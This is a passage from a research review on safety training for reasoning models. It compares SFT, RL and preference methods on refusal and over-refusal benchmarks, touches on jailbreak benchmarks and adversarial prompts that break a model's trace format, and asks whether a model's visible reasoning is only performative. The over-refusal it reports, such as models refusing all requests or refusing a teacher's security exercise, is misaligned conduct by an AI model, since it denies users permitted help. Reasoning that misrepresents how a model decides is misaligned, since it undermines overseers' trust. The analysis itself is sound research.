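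The comparison with RL without reasoning comes closest to a controlled test of whether reasoning helps safety training. Both versions started from the same chat model and trained on the same requests with the same reward, but one had no reasoning traces in either stage. However, a model this small has little ability to refuse well without reasoning first, so it may gain more from reasoning than a large one would.

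Kim and colleagues also say that TARS models think longer about ambiguous requests. The models' reasoning traces are longer for professional advice than for hate speech, which fits the claim, but all these requests come from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model may be expected to refuse. The test also compares different topics rather than clear and ambiguous requests on the same topic, so the traces might be longer because legal or medical questions take more words to discuss.

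### Comparing SFT and RL on the same requests

TARS turns a chat model into a reasoning model, while *Beyond SFT* tests RL on models that already reason. It trains each of two models on STAR-1's harmful requests, once by SFT on STAR-1's traces and answers and once by RL, with a general-purpose reward model scoring the model's own traces and answers. The table includes SFT on SafeChain for comparison. AttaQ scores run from 0 to 1, AIR-Bench measures the share of harmful requests refused, and accuracy is the average of four math and science tests.

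| | AttaQ safety score | AIR-Bench refusals (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distilled Qwen 7B** | 0.37 | 26 | 54.5 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 25 | 52.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 59 | 54.5 |
| RL on STAR-1 requests | 0.78 | 66 | 55.9 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.73 | 40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 29 | 64.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 51 | 68.1 |
| RL on STAR-1 requests | 0.81 | 58 | 68.5 |

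RL had the best results on all three measures in both models. The averages only partly support the paper's conclusion that SFT damages reasoning and RL protects it. SFT on STAR-1 didn't lower either model's average accuracy, although the distilled model lost 1.7 points on the science test. The clear losses came from SafeChain and from R2D-R1, which lowered Qwen3-8B's average by nearly 8 points. The choice of examples made far more difference than the choice between SFT and RL. RL's main advantage may be that it doesn't need good example responses.

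The bigger gap in the evidence is that the main comparison leaves out over-refusal. Both methods trained only on harmful requests, which is how early TARS models learned to refuse everything. The RL-trained models here don't refuse everything, since they still solve mathematics problems, and a general reward model may have helped by favouring informative refusals. But they could still refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous, as models do after SFT on STAR-1.

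### Protecting accuracy during training

*SAVeR$^2$* combines several of these ideas and adds a way to limit the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, first use SFT to teach a fixed pattern, in which the model assesses the request, identifies and justifies the risk, refuses and suggests something else. They then use RL with a reward made of four parts:

$$R = R_{\rm reasoning} + \alpha_1 R_{\rm harmless} + \alpha_2 R_{\rm consistent} + \alpha_3 R_{\rm useful}.$$

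The first part rewards an explicit safety assessment in the trace. The other parts reward keeping harmful content out of the whole response, reaching the same verdict in the trace and the answer, and giving constructive advice. Each α sets the weight of one part. A language model scores the parts using guidelines that another model has written for each request, for example a list of harmful details to look for.

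The training data also includes mathematics, code and harmless requests. At each step, the method computes one gradient for safety, *g_s*, and one for reasoning, *g_r*. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would affect an objective most. If the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and the method replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

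In a model with only two weights, the safety gradient might be *g_s* = (3, −1) and the reasoning gradient *g_r* = (0, 2). Their inner product is −2, so the corrected safety gradient is (3, −1) + ½(0, 2) = (3, 0). The correction removes the part that would have undone the reasoning update and leaves the rest unchanged. When the conflict is severe, little of the safety gradient is left, so the method also selects the reasoning examples that conflict with it least.

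Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, and they report better safety and fewer needless refusals without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But the mathematics rules out a loss only for very small steps and only on the kinds of reasoning in the training batch, and small errors can add up over many steps. LoRA training and ThinkSafe barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that simpler methods can also come close to removing the tax.

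### Teaching chat models to give reasons first

If the benefit comes from reasoning about safety, a model without any training in long mathematical reasoning should also gain from it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this on three pretrained models. They fine-tuned each in three ways:

- Ordinary SFT used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety examples from BeaverTails.
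- Reasoning-augmented SFT added a chain of reasoning before the safety decision.
- ORPO, a preference method, learned from 11,179 pairs of chosen and rejected replies to the BeaverTails requests.

Llama Guard judged harmful compliance, and a search for stock phrases counted refusals.

| (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT** | | | |
| SFT | 34.3 | 31.0 | 7.4 |
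| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| **Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak** | | | |
| SFT | 47.8 | 44.2 | 35.3 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 38.6 | 36.6 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 3.4 | 18.8 |
| **Over-refusal, XSTest** | | | |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.0 | 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8 | 0.8 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 34.4 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

Adding reasoning to SFT lowered both StrongREJECT compliance and over-refusal in all three models, so they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This improvement didn't depend on learning to reason about mathematics first. But adding reasoning hardly helped with the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak, where careful reasoning ought to be most useful.

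ORPO made the models safer than reasoning did, most clearly on WildJailbreak. Its data may explain some of this, because all its pairs seem to come from BeaverTails, while four fifths of the SFT examples were ordinary instructions. Reasoning did better than ORPO on over-refusal in two of the three models. But Gemma's rate of 0.8% is suspiciously low, possibly because a model that explains its decision before refusing doesn't always use the phrases that were searched for.

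The three kinds of training also affected the models' internals differently. Refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the signal separating harmful from harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented SFT. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a distinct way of computing refusal. A simpler explanation may be that a model that reasons first doesn't need to prepare a refusal while processing the request.

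In the STAR-1 experiment, by contrast, chat models did slightly better without reasoning traces. Training on the traces may have disrupted the refusal behavior those models had already learned, whereas Nguyen and colleagues started from pretrained models that had not learned to refuse. The TARS result doesn't fit this explanation well, because its starting model was a chat model and still gained from reasoning. The training method may matter as much as the starting point, because RL reinforces the reasoning that works for a model, whereas SFT trains it to imitate another model's reasoning.

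What a chat model learns to reason about could matter too. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that training directly on refusals makes models rely on superficial cues, and that reasoning based on varied guidelines generalizes better to unfamiliar attacks. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that long lists of rules make a model rigid. For example, a model might refuse to help a teacher with a security exercise on the class's own practice website because a rule forbids describing attacks. Its method adds example cases to the rules and uses RL on the model's own reasoning. The paper reports fewer needless refusals and greater safety, so the format of a policy may determine whether reasoning about it improves a model's judgement or only makes it comply more strictly.

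### Whether the deliberation does any work

A model can learn to write about a policy without using it to decide. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* raises the concern that the written reasoning is a layer between the model's real reasoning and its answer. Ri and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and found that most visible changes of mind are performative, which gives the concern some support.

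GPT-OSS-20B is the best open model for examining this, because OpenAI trained it with both stages of deliberative alignment. Its traces look like policy reasoning. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked it how to equip a drug laboratory, the trace classed the request as disallowed and named the policy category, "Illicit behavior". Its answers also follow its traces very closely, which rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the model discusses the policy and then answers regardless. But this match reveals little about the reasoning itself, because a trace that ends with "we must refuse" already contains the decision.

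GPT-OSS-20B settles on an outcome gradually, which is stronger evidence that its reasoning affects the outcome, because a model that had already decided at the start would not behave that way. Longer reasoning also helped it handle harmful goals hidden in fragments. The benefit is less clear on ordinary requests, where reasoning mostly made the model more cautious whether or not the request was harmful.

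For models trained with RL, some of the benefit appears to be present before the reasoning trace begins. Kim and colleagues compared their models' activations, taken before any reasoning, for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sound dangerous. The TARS model separated the two groups more clearly than the version trained by RL without reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the activations were reduced to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

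A second result from the same paper supports the same conclusion. Some adversarial prompts broke the format of the TARS model's responses and kept it from finishing a proper trace. The model still responded safely in 83.8% of those cases, compared with 92.8% when the format stayed intact. The prompts that broke the format may also have been the most effective attacks, in which case an intact trace improves safety by even less than the nine-point difference suggests.

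*Beyond SFT* provides some evidence of how RL affects the deliberation that remains. It measured how uncertain the distilled Qwen 7B model was about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which seem to open a new line of thought. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of uncertainty. On mathematics problems, the average was 3.12 bits before safety training and 3.00 after RL. On harmful requests, it was 0.24 before and 0.09 after. So even before safety training, "wait" rarely marked a real choice when the request was harmful, and RL made the model safer but reduced its uncertainty further. That may be the right outcome for plainly harmful requests, which need little deliberation. The measurement doesn't cover ambiguous requests, where a model would need to consider alternatives for longer.
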